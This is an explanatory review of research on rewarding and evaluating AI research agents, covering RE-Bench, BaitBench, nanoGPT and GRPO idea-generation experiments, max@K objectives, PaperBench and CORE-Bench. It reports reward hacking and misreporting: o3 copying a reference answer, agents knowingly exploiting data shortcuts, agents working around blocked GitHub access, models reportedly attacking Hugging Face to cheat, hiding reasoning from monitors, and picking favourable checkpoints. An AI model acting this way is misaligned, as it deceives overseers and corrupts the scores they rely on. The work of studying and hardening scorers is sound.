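*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* found that a one-sentence warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut o3's cheating rate from ten in ten to three in ten, while telling it that it couldn't just copy the reference model had no effect. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but the warning was one of several prompts tried, and an LLM judge that the engineer had tested on only a few examples decided what counted as cheating. The engineer suggests that o3 treated the task as a game and the warning as one of its rules. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

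*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in several scenarios, one of them adapted from RE-Bench, and found that o3 cheated by far the most. The rate of cheating also depends on the type of task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks and found unprompted hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research-pipeline tasks, but in only 2.9% of attempts at task-specific ones.

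The problem persists in newer models. Rogero reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's suite of software tasks, and that METR therefore didn't consider the results a robust measure of its abilities.

### BaitBench: shortcuts in the data

An agent can inflate its score by exploiting the scorer, as it does when it copies the reference file, or by exploiting the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) presents three artificial machine learning tasks that each contain a shortcut in the data. The agent gets training data, a public test set and a read-only script that scores its predictions on that set. A second, hidden test set lacks the shortcut, so it shows whether an improvement was real.

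In the first task, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The number to predict combines a part that can be learned from the row's features (40% of the variance), an offset specific to the entity (40%) and random noise (20%). Each entity in the public test set also has four rows in the training data. A model that uses only the features has a typical error of at best √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations. A script that looks up the entity and averages its four training values picks up the offset too, and cuts the error to about 0.5. The hidden test set has only new entities, so the lookup doesn't work there.

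The second task works similarly, except that test rows have near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, each label is set by a coin flip, so the right conclusion is that there is nothing to learn. An agent can still get an impressive score by trying many models. The smallest version has 20 test rows, and the best of 100 sets of random guesses would typically get 15 or 16 right.

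Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on these tasks for a total of 1,258 runs and had two language models judge each run. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate among the rest was 46.8%. The entity task had the highest rate, 82.5%, and the coin-flip task had the lowest, 16.3%.

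Some of these runs were probably honest mistakes. Rows from the same entity have almost identical features, so a standard method such as nearest neighbours would find the shortcut even if the agent never noticed it. The judges were told to count a run as hacking if the submitted solution showed the expected gap between the two test sets, whatever the agent had intended. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges called hacking, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Those 404 runs, about a third of all runs, give a better estimate of how often agents knowingly submitted a bad solution. Prasad and colleagues report awareness in more than 90% of hacked runs, but they count general remarks about overfitting as awareness.

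The effect of instructions is stronger evidence. In half of the runs, the prompt told agents to discard any improvement that seemed to come from leakage, duplicates or overlapping entities. This describes the shortcuts almost exactly, yet the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. In a smaller test, agents also had to label each experiment as valid or invalid before submitting. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, this made no difference (56.3% with the labels, 55.6% without).

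The instruction changed agents' write-ups more than the solutions they submitted. In matched pairs of runs where the agent hacked both with and without the instruction, it openly called its method invalid in 9.7% of runs without the instruction and 26.5% with it. Training on the public score alone would still have reinforced those solutions, even though the write-ups disclosed the problem.

### Scorers that are harder to game

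Since instructions achieve so little, developers have to fix the scorer, and in the fine-tuning task one fix leads to another. Developers could first move the reference file to a machine that the agent can't reach, but the agent could then run the slow training once, save the result, and submit a script that loads it. To prevent that, the scorer can run the submitted script on a clean machine with new training data. It then also has to run the original script on the same data to produce a new reference.

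That last step takes 272 seconds on four GPUs, or about 0.3 GPU-hours. A full eight-hour attempt uses up to 32 GPU-hours, so the check adds about 1%, and less if several rollouts share the same new data. The compute savings are smaller if the agent requests a protected score after every change. Developers could let the agent use a rough local score while it works and base the reward only on the final protected score.

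Protecting the scorer takes more than making a file read-only. In BaitBench, agents couldn't edit the scoring script, but the test answers were in the same folder, and agents were merely instructed not to use them. Full isolation usually means cutting off the internet, which rules out some legitimate work, including two of the RE-Bench tasks. Agents may also try to get around the barrier. Rogero describes how agents tried other commands after Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked some access to the code-hosting site GitHub. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Isolating strong agents therefore requires security engineers and is expensive.

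Fresh data helps only if the shortcut fails on it. In BaitBench's entity task, the shortcut would still work on new rows from the same entities. Someone has to decide in advance that the model should work for new entities and then hold back whole entities, which leaves less data for training. That loss is negligible with artificial data but can be serious with hospital records or user logs. A policy can also overfit a hidden test set that developers keep reusing, as with competition graders.

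Recomputing the result independently from the submitted code catches invented numbers and stored results, but not an entity lookup, which produces the same misleading score unless the data changes too. This check adds little compute when the product is a fast script, but can nearly double the compute when the product is a model that took hours to train.

Rechecking only a sample of rollouts saves money but requires heavy penalties for cheating. Suppose developers recheck one rollout in ten, and compare the cheat worth 3.76 with an honest script worth 0.5. Cheating earns 0.9 × 3.76 = 3.38 on average before any penalty, so the penalty must exceed about 29 for honesty to earn more. A reward of −29 would make the differences between honest scripts in its GRPO group negligible by comparison, much as the −10 for crashes would. If the reward were capped, a smaller penalty would be enough, but a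 cap at the reference solution's level would also give Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47-second script no more credit than a 94-second one.

Developers can also have a language model read the agent's work and flag cheating, but such monitors make mistakes. On 25 hard BaitBench cases with clear labels, each model acting as judge agreed with the human verdict 19 times. If the monitor's verdict is part of the reward, models can also learn to hide their reasoning while they keep cheating, as Rogero notes. It seems safer to use the monitor to find flaws in the scorer and then fix them. Developers can repair a scorer this way, but a predictor that the policy has learned to fool may have no single flaw to fix.

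## Running a model's own research ideas: the nanoGPT and GRPO experiments

An execution reward can fail because the agent cheats, as o3 did on RE-Bench when it copied the stored answer. Training can also go wrong when the agent doesn't cheat and every score is correct. Si and colleagues found this when they let language models propose any change to a training recipe in plain English, ran the proposals automatically, and fed the measured results back to the models. Using the results to guide a search led to recipes far better than the original ones. Using them as a reward for reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best one, and on one task the policy ended up proposing the same two ideas nearly every time.

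### From a paragraph of English to a score

The ideator, the model that proposes ideas, is the only part of the system that learns. The rest is a three-part automated executor that takes in a batch of ideas and returns a benchmark score for each.

The *implementer* turns ideas into code. It gives a coding model the idea and the existing program, and the model generates ten versions of the change in parallel, each written as a list of lines to add and remove. If a version can't be applied to the program, the coding model is given the error log and tries again, up to twice. The implementer keeps the first version that can be applied. That version may still contain a bug or carry out the idea badly, so the final score depends on both the idea and its implementation.

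The *scheduler* regularly checks for new programs, works out what hardware each one needs and queues it. The *worker*, a cluster of GPUs, runs the experiment and uploads the results. If the program crashes, the worker stops and the program gets no score.

### Two tasks and their leaks

The pre-training task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Si and colleagues fixed the training time at 25 minutes and used one divided by the final loss as the reward. The original recipe reaches a loss of 3.255, for a reward of about 0.307. Fixing the time avoids the bias towards fast scripts that affected training on Kaggle competitions, because working runs all take about the same time.

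The post-training task starts from a program that uses GRPO to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model at mathematics. The ideas are meant to improve this recipe, and the reward is the highest validation accuracy that the model reaches within a fixed time. GRPO is also the algorithm that later trains the ideator. Below, "the post-training task" refers to the recipe, and "GRPO" refers only to the algorithm as used to train the ideator.

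During early development, the models' changes to the pre-training program several times let the small model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without real learning. Si and colleagues fixed this by freezing the evaluation settings and running the final validation one token at a time, so the small model can't see later text. For the post-training task, they put the validation code in a separate file that the executor can't read or modify.

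Most ideas from the strongest models ran successfully. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented their own ideas, over 90% ran on the pre-training task. How many ideas ran depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On the post-training task, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 did.

### Evolutionary search

In evolutionary search, the ideator's parameters stay fixed and only its prompt changes. It proposes a first batch of ideas (50 for the post-training task, 80 for pre-training), and the executor scores them. In each later round, part of the batch combines the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the baseline. The rest must be completely different from a random sample of earlier ideas. The split starts at half and half and shifts towards combining. The results after ten rounds were:

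| | Post-training task (accuracy) | Pre-training task (time to target loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 48.0% | 35.9 min |
| Best recipe from search | 69.4% | 19.7 min |
| Best human recipe | 68.8% | 2.1 min |

The human result on the post-training task comes from a Stanford graduate class whose students competed on the same problem. The search's 0.6-point lead over the best student is too small to mean much, especially because the search picked its winner from about 500 ideas by validation accuracy. On pre-training, the search made the recipe 1.8 times as fast, while people on the speedrun leaderboard had made it 17 times as fast by December 2025.

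The models searched differently. Sonnet found the 69.4% recipe in the second round. It used a plainer version of the training algorithm, without GRPO's clipping and reweighting, which worked better in this set-up, and then tuned the settings. About 41% of its ideas on this task only changed settings, compared with 5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Opus. GPT-5 and Opus proposed mostly new algorithms and reached only 60.0% and 61.6%. On pre-training, Opus did best, with a mixture of architectural changes, tuned settings and averaging of the model's parameters over time. Only Opus clearly kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

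Using earlier results improved the search. Over the first three rounds with GPT-5 on pre-training, the search clearly beat the best of an equal number of independent samples, but most of the gain came from a few exceptional ideas. On the post-training task, ideas that ran successfully averaged between 44% and 48% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of idea, so a typical idea was no better than the unmodified recipe.

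### Reinforcement learning raised the average but not the best

For reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO. Each task had a single prompt containing the original program and a request to improve it. They used very large groups of ideas, 256 per step for post-training and 128 for pre-training. An idea that failed to run earned a reward of zero. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs, so one step could occupy 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 430 GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues, whose method is described later, replace most runs with predictions to avoid this kind of heavy computation.

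The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 steps on post-training, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps on pre-training. The highest reward in each step fluctuated without a clear trend. Si and colleagues argue that the highest reward matters more than the average, because in research one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas with a good average.

Even the rise in average reward may be weak evidence that the ideas got better, because a higher share of working programs could account for all of it. On pre-training, an idea that runs but changes nothing gets a reward of 0.307. If 63% of ideas ran and got exactly that reward, the average would be 0.194. If 80% did, it would be 0.246. The paper also describes the change as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures appear to be one divided by the average rewards, including the zeros for failed runs, rather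 than the average loss of the runs that worked.

The searches used Claude and GPT-5, while the reinforcement learning used Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model, so these results don't show that search is better than reinforcement learning in general. It isn't clear how well Qwen3-30B would have done with search, or how well Claude Opus would have done with reinforcement learning.

### Why the ideas collapsed

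At the start of training on the pre-training task, 51 of the 128 ideas in a step proposed one of two simple changes. One swaps a standard normalization layer for another. The other evaluates a running average of the model's parameters instead of the latest ones. By step 68, these two changes made up 119 of the 128 ideas.

The ideator's reasoning also became much shorter, although the ideas stayed about the same length. By contrast, reasoning usually gets longer when models learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas from the first 20 steps by reasoning length and found that those with the longest reasoning ran less often than those with the shortest. They suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which are harder to implement, and that training therefore favored shorter reasoning.

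Suppose a safe idea scores 0.5 when it runs and runs 90% of the time, while an ambitious idea scores 0.7 when it runs but runs only 40% of the time. If failures score zero, the safe idea averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the ambitious one averages 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average, so it favours the safe idea, even though a researcher who could try each a few times would prefer the ambitious one.

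The actual pre-training reward favors avoiding crashes over improving the recipe even more strongly. The best recipe from the search reached a loss of 3.1407, which gets a reward of 0.318, only 0.011 more than the original recipe's 0.307. A crash gets 0. An idea as good as the best recipe would therefore have to run at least 96.5% of the time to match the average reward of a trivial change that always runs. GRPO also gives the two similar advantages when they run. In a group where 63% of ideas run and perform like the baseline, a trivial change receives an advantage of about 0.76 and an idea as good as the best recipe receives 0.84, so the policy mostly learns to avoid crashes and learns very little about finding better recipes.

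One might therefore improve the executor instead of the training algorithm. If a better coder got the ambitious idea to run 65% of the time, the idea's expected reward would be 0.455, higher than the safe idea's. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this choice to test models' judgment. Given these results, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective so that training improves the best ideas. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to improve the executor, which the test counts as the researchers' own choice.

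A better executor would help, but probably wouldn't prevent the collapse. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found the same narrowing when they trained an ideator on predicted results, with no programs running during training. Their reward model learned from the history of code repositories which changes had worked. When they sorted the ideas into families of methods, they found that the range of families narrowed while the wording stayed varied. They also compared three reward models that put pairs of ideas in the right order 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. With the most accurate one, the largest family grew to 62.5% of ideas, compared with 49.1% for the least accurate. So crashes may speed up the collapse, but it can happen without them. If one family scores somewhat better on average, GRPO reinforces it, and a more accurate reward makes that preference more consistent. The next group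 then contains more of that family, and rarer families get fewer chances to show a good result.

### Attempts to keep ideas diverse

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task and stopped each one early because it showed no clear gain. One added a random selection of earlier ideas and results to the prompt, which made little difference. Another rewarded the policy for longer output, with a bonus of up to 0.3 per rollout. The policy's reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise.

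In the third attempt, they penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous step. The ideas stayed about as varied as before, and the reward rose roughly as it had without the penalty. Zou and colleagues' results suggest a reason why this might not be enough. A policy can satisfy a penalty on shared words by describing the same method in new words. (During the search, Sonnet had proposed a similar diversity bonus for the mathematics model. It ran successfully and scored 19.2%, far below the original 48.0%.)

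Zou and colleagues instead label each idea with its family and estimate each family's average reward from a fixed set of earlier ideas. They subtract more from the rewards of ideas whose family has a high average, but leave the reward of the best idea from each family in the group unchanged. Suppose a group contains three versions of parameter averaging, which earn 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47, and one new attention design, which earns 0.46. GRPO would discourage the attention design because its reward is below the group's mean. If the amount subtracted for parameter averaging is 0.05, the rewards become 0.50, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.46. The attention design's reward is now above the mean, so the policy keeps proposing similar designs.

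On a benchmark built from nanoGPT speedrun records, the largest family made up 41.5% of ideas before reinforcement learning, 62.1% after GRPO and 33.5% with the correction. Rewarding randomness in word choice, the more common remedy, left it at 64.3%. The model had only half a billion parameters, and the benchmark checks which family an idea belongs to, not whether it works. Zou and colleagues did run ideas in an industrial recommender system, where greater variety helped more when several ideas could be tried. The correction raised the share of cases with a successful idea among the top three from 79% to 83%, but raised the share in which the top idea succeeded only from 68% to 69%.

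### Rewarding the best of a group

If only the best idea matters, it seems natural to train for that directly, and the max@K objective does this by using the expected reward of the best of K samples. With K = 1 it is ordinary reinforcement learning. For the safe and ambitious ideas above, assuming that failures are independent, the best of two attempts earns an average of 0.495 for the safe idea and 0.448 for the ambitious one. With three attempts, the ambitious idea leads by 0.549 to 0.500, even though it still fails more often, because only the best attempt counts.

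*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn this into an advantage for each rollout. The advantage is the average best reward of the sets of K rollouts that include that rollout, minus the average best reward of the sets that don't. For example, if four ideas have rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and K is 2, every pair that includes the 0.7 idea has a best reward of 0.7. The pairs without it have best rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.33, so the 0.7 idea's advantage is 0.37.

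The table compares this with ordinary training (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation) and with exponential weighting, which also favours the best. Scales differ between rows, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Objective | Crash (0) | Crash (0) | Idea scoring 0.5 | Idea scoring 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Best of 2 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
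| Best of 3 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Exponential weighting | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.04 | 1.93 |

With K = 3, training discourages the 0.5 idea exactly as much as the crashes, because neither would have improved on the 0.7 idea. This removes the incentive to play safe, but the policy learns from fewer of its samples. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning for the best of K is in general K times as demanding as ordinary reinforcement learning. Takashiro and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems with known answers, not on research ideas. Compared with an earlier max@K method, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another.

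Exponential weighting has produced more striking results. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use it in a method called TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one open problem and keeps only the best solution it finds. Each rollout's weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}}$$

and its advantage is $w - 1$, apart from a penalty for straying from the original model. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the update on the highest rewards. The method adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because a high value early on makes training unstable and a low value later makes small improvements count for almost nothing. The last row of the table uses $\beta = 5.6$, which is about what its rule would choose for those four rewards.

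TTT-Discover also starts most attempts from an earlier solution. It favours solutions that scored well or led to a good result, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. An open model set records on several problems, using 50 steps of 512 rollouts at about $500 per problem. Its GPU program for a step in protein-structure prediction took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It also improved the best known bound on a problem posed by Erdős in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. In a second GPU competition, however, its programs were no better than the top human entry, and on one of the mathematical inequalities it fell just short of the record.

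Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for the first GPU program:

| Training | Starts from earlier solutions? | Best run time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential weighting | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Each figure comes from the best program in a run, so luck plays some part, but the pattern is still informative. Training on the average reward achieved little with or without earlier solutions, which fits what Si and colleagues found. Exponential weighting also achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch, as in Si and colleagues' main reinforcement learning runs, so changing only the objective in those runs might not have been enough.

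Tian and Yang later ran reinforcement learning on the nanoGPT speedrun. Their policy proposes changes to one of its own best earlier programs, and a separate frontier model writes the code. With their penalty for running time, the final loss was below the 3.28 target by a margin 85.7% larger than with ordinary reinforcement learning. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also separates the proposer from the executor. It trains the proposer with an objective that favours the best proposals and keeps the nine-billion-parameter executor fixed. It beat an evolutionary search with the same executor on all eleven benchmark tasks.

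Favouring the best result can, however, make the ideas less diverse. If one approach leads early, the policy concentrates on it and may miss another that would have overtaken it. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of algorithms that TTT-Discover produced on four mathematical problems. By the fifth round it had fallen to 0.65 bits, equivalent to about one and a half equally common algorithms. They then trained five versions of the policy side by side and added a bonus for rollouts on which the versions disagreed. This kept the variety at about 1.42 bits, or between two and three algorithms, and raised the best reward on three of the four problems.

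*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus for unusual choices of words or code that lead the model into states a small predictor fails to predict. Averaged over three runs, this beat TTT-Discover's objective on five of six mathematical problems. Both results suggest that an objective aimed at finding the best idea works better with a separate incentive to explore.

These methods have mostly succeeded where a test takes little compute. TTT-Discover's 25,600 rollouts would take up to about 85,000 GPU-hours on Si and colleagues' pre-training task. Training may not be necessary, either. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) left the model's parameters unchanged and wrote lessons from earlier attempts into a memory the model could read. This scored better than training in every setting tested, across five mathematical tasks,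 and used about 83% to 85% less compute in one set-up. But a memory of lessons about one problem may not help much with the next, and these results don't show that a policy trained on one problem has become better at research.

### What the measured gain leaves untested

Si and colleagues' experiments tested even the best ideas only under narrow conditions. An idea that improves a 25-minute training run of a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger, or for one trained on other data. Sonnet's finding that a simpler algorithm beats GRPO may also be specific to the model, dataset and time limit used. Developers could check this by rerunning the best ideas at larger scales. They could also make those results part of the reward, but only for a few ideas because the runs are expensive.

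A higher score also doesn't show that an idea is new. Several of the models' proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models hadn't looked up. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that automated researchers could contribute to frontier research, but they didn't assess novelty. The reward wouldn't have distinguished a rediscovery from an invention, and it would have been slightly higher for a well-tuned learning rate than for a new architecture that performed slightly worse.

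The reward also doesn't measure whether an idea is interesting, meaning that it explains something or raises further questions. Si and colleagues suggest adding novelty and interestingness to the reward if someone finds a way to compute them. Running the experiment longer or on more GPUs wouldn't measure either one.

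## PaperBench: reproducing a published result as the reward

Si and colleagues could score ideas automatically because each of their tasks was scored by a single number. A published paper usually reports several experiments, and an agent that tries to reproduce it may get some right and others wrong. The target results are known and the agent's code actually runs, but someone has to judge whether the code does what the paper describes and whether the results support the same conclusions.

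*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind from OpenAI. It uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, singled out for presentation in 2024. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can browse the web but has to write all the code itself, without using the authors' code. Its submission must include a script that reruns everything, which the benchmark runs on a fresh machine so that leftover result files can't be mistaken for new ones. The scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few submissions contained anything close to the full experiments.

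### From a rubric to a score

Each paper has a rubric that one of its authors helped to write. The rubric is a tree that splits the paper's contributions into smaller and smaller requirements until each one is specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves, which are of three types. *Code development* leaves cover whether the code correctly implements something, *execution* leaves cover whether a particular experiment ran, and *result match* leaves cover whether the experiment's outcome agrees with the paper. Every leaf gets 0 or 1, and every branch gets the weighted average of the items below it.

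Suppose a paper claims that skipping problems a small model already solves raises its accuracy from 45% to 50%, while skipping the same number at random doesn't help. An invented rubric gives the main experiment a weight of 3 and the random control a weight of 1:

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight in branch | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Code skips solved problems | Code development | 1 | 1 | 18.75% |
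| Main experiment | Both recipes were trained | Execution | 1 | 1 | 18.75% |
| Main experiment | Accuracy rises by about 5 points | Result match | 2 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Random control | Code skips random problems | Code development | 1 | 1 | 6.25% |
| Random control | Control was trained | Execution | 1 | 0 | 6.25% |
| Random control | Accuracy doesn't rise | Result match | 2 | 0 | 12.5% |

The main experiment scores 2/4 and the control 1/4, so the submission scores (3 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25) / 4, or about 44%, without reproducing any result. Starace and colleagues included the other two types of leaf to give credit for partial progress. In training, this credit would let GRPO compare attempts that all fail to match the paper, but it would also reward code that never runs.

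### How far to trust the judge

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use an LLM judge. It grades each leaf separately after picking out the ten most relevant files. They tested it on partial reproductions of five papers that people had already graded. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it agreed with people on 83% of leaves, compared with 48% for random guessing, at a cost of $66 per submission. (Its F1 score, which balances wrongly passed against wrongly failed leaves, was also 0.83.)

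Judge errors on one leaf in six would do little harm to the reward if they were random. If the judge misgraded 17% of the leaves that should pass and 17% of those that should fail, a true score of 20% would be graded as about 30%, and a true score of 80% as about 70%. GRPO cancels this shift and compression. With about 400 equally weighted leaves and independent errors, the remaining noise would be around two percentage points.

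Errors that favour a particular kind of submission are more dangerous. The judge reads the agent's own documentation when grading any type of leaf, so a policy might learn to write persuasive documentation. For result match leaves, the judge also sees the script that launches the experiments and their output, but not the rest of the source code. A program that printed the paper's numbers could pass those leaves, worth half the total in the invented rubric, even if it failed the code leaves. Developers could refuse to count a result unless the code behind it passes, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge still needs testing against submissions designed to fool it.

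Training on PaperBench would also be very expensive. A 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in 2025, so a GRPO group of eight attempts, with grading, would have cost about $3,700.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the main 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, either claiming to have finished or giving up. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop, o1's score rose to 24.4%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but gained little after the first hour.

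The scores reported in 2026 are far higher. Qwen's August model card lists 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. These scores are from PaperBench Code-Dev, a less expensive version that grades only the code development leaves and runs nothing. The submission in the invented example would score 100% on it. The 2026 scores should be compared with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, though the judge has also changed. Models have clearly become much better at writing the code for a paper. It is less clear whether running that code would reproduce the paper's results, because Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between Code-Dev scores and full scores.

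The more recent *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests full reproduction outside machine learning. It sets 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, and reruns every submission from scratch. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59.1% of the rubric points on average, but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. It did better at building the scientific model (72.7%) and running it (69.4%) than at producing evidence for the paper's claim (52.8%). In one task on an optical component, it got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation, so a reward for code that runs would not have reflected most of what went wrong.

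### CORE-Bench: rerunning the authors' code

The judge is unnecessary if the task is narrow enough. *CORE-Bench* (2024) draws 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets each paper's code and data, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. A program can then compare its answers with the correct ones.

Agents have more or less solved this. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent answered every task correctly in a revised version of the hardest level. The revision was needed because the original 45 tasks contained 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 of the tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the repository. Many of these problems went unnoticed while agents were too weak to run into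 them. Rewarding a policy for solving the original tasks would have taught it to look for old output files before running anything.

Grading again requires some judgement when the agent has to write the code, because the agent could copy the target number from the paper. *RECLAIM* (2026) requires the agent to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers within a stated tolerance, and also audits how the agent produced it. The agent can use any faithful method, including one the original researchers never tried.

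### Training an agent to reproduce figures

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used reproduction directly as a reward in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They created 310 tasks by removing individual result figures from 100 well-known papers. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce the missing figure. That is often too little for the original experiment, so the agent must design a smaller one that still tests the claim.

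A language model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. An LLM judge then inspects the code, the agent's actions and the original figure, and gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five criteria: visual match, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method, use of the compute budget and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of these scores. For the later part of training, the reward was averaged over three judgements per rollout, and the judge also divided the credit among the agent's turns. In a rollout with two equally long turns, for example, the important one might get 1.5 times the usual update and the other 0.5 times. When credit was made equal again, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

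The trained agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that delegates coding to GPT-5.5. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks, which came from a different area (AI for science). In one task, the network that the figure depends on didn't train properly. When Faraday's coding assistant started setting the network's parameters by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5 working alone steered the network towards the expected behaviour and picked a favourable checkpoint.

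The same judge supplied both the training rewards and these final scores, so part of Faraday's lead may come from being trained to score well with that judge. However, when Falck and colleagues used the judge's feedback to optimise GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, its scores barely improved. They also asked people to rank attempts on ten tasks where this judge disagreed strongly with a simpler one. The judge and a person agreed on the order of about 60% of pairs, while two people agreed on 65%. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, where chance would give about 14. But Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge strongly favoured Faraday, so this doesn't show that people prefer it on average.

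### Rubrics for plans that nobody runs

Papers can also supply rubrics for work that is too slow, expensive or risky to run. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model extract a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of several thousand papers. The policy sees only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the original policy grades it with the rubric in hand, which makes grading easier than planning. A requirement counts only if the relevant part of the plan also meets seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward is

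$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{requirements satisfied}}{\text{total requirements}} - \text{format penalty}$$

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or isn't marked off correctly, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that satisfies seven of the ten requirements scores 0.7, and the same plan padded to 800 words scores −0.3. Without a limit, plans grew much longer, partly because a longer plan touches on more requirements.

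Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO and asked 25 experts to compare its plans with the original model's on 100 machine learning goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, though the average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They rated its plans as more thorough and more likely to lead to good results. But they preferred its plans in only 44% of comparisons on how clear the plans were to execute and 36% on feasibility.

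Some of this seems to come from the grader. It rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as less efficient. After about step 120, the two models' overall scores also diverged, and the plans filled up with superfluous detail. To deal with this overoptimisation, Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100. They had also dropped the usual penalty for straying from the original model, because doing so raised the share of requirements satisfied from 23.3% to 29.7% in tests with a smaller policy.

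The rubric reward measures how well a plan covers what one paper's authors thought necessary, so a good plan that takes a different route could lose points. This makes it neither an execution reward nor a predicted-impact reward. In the example rubric that Goel and colleagues print, about half of the requirements restate the goal. *PaperGym* (2026) tries to prevent such leakage by building the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. Nobody carried out the plans in Goel and colleagues' study, so the experts' preferences reflect how promising the plans looked, which may differ from how they would have turned out.

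### Papers that are wrong, and papers the model remembers

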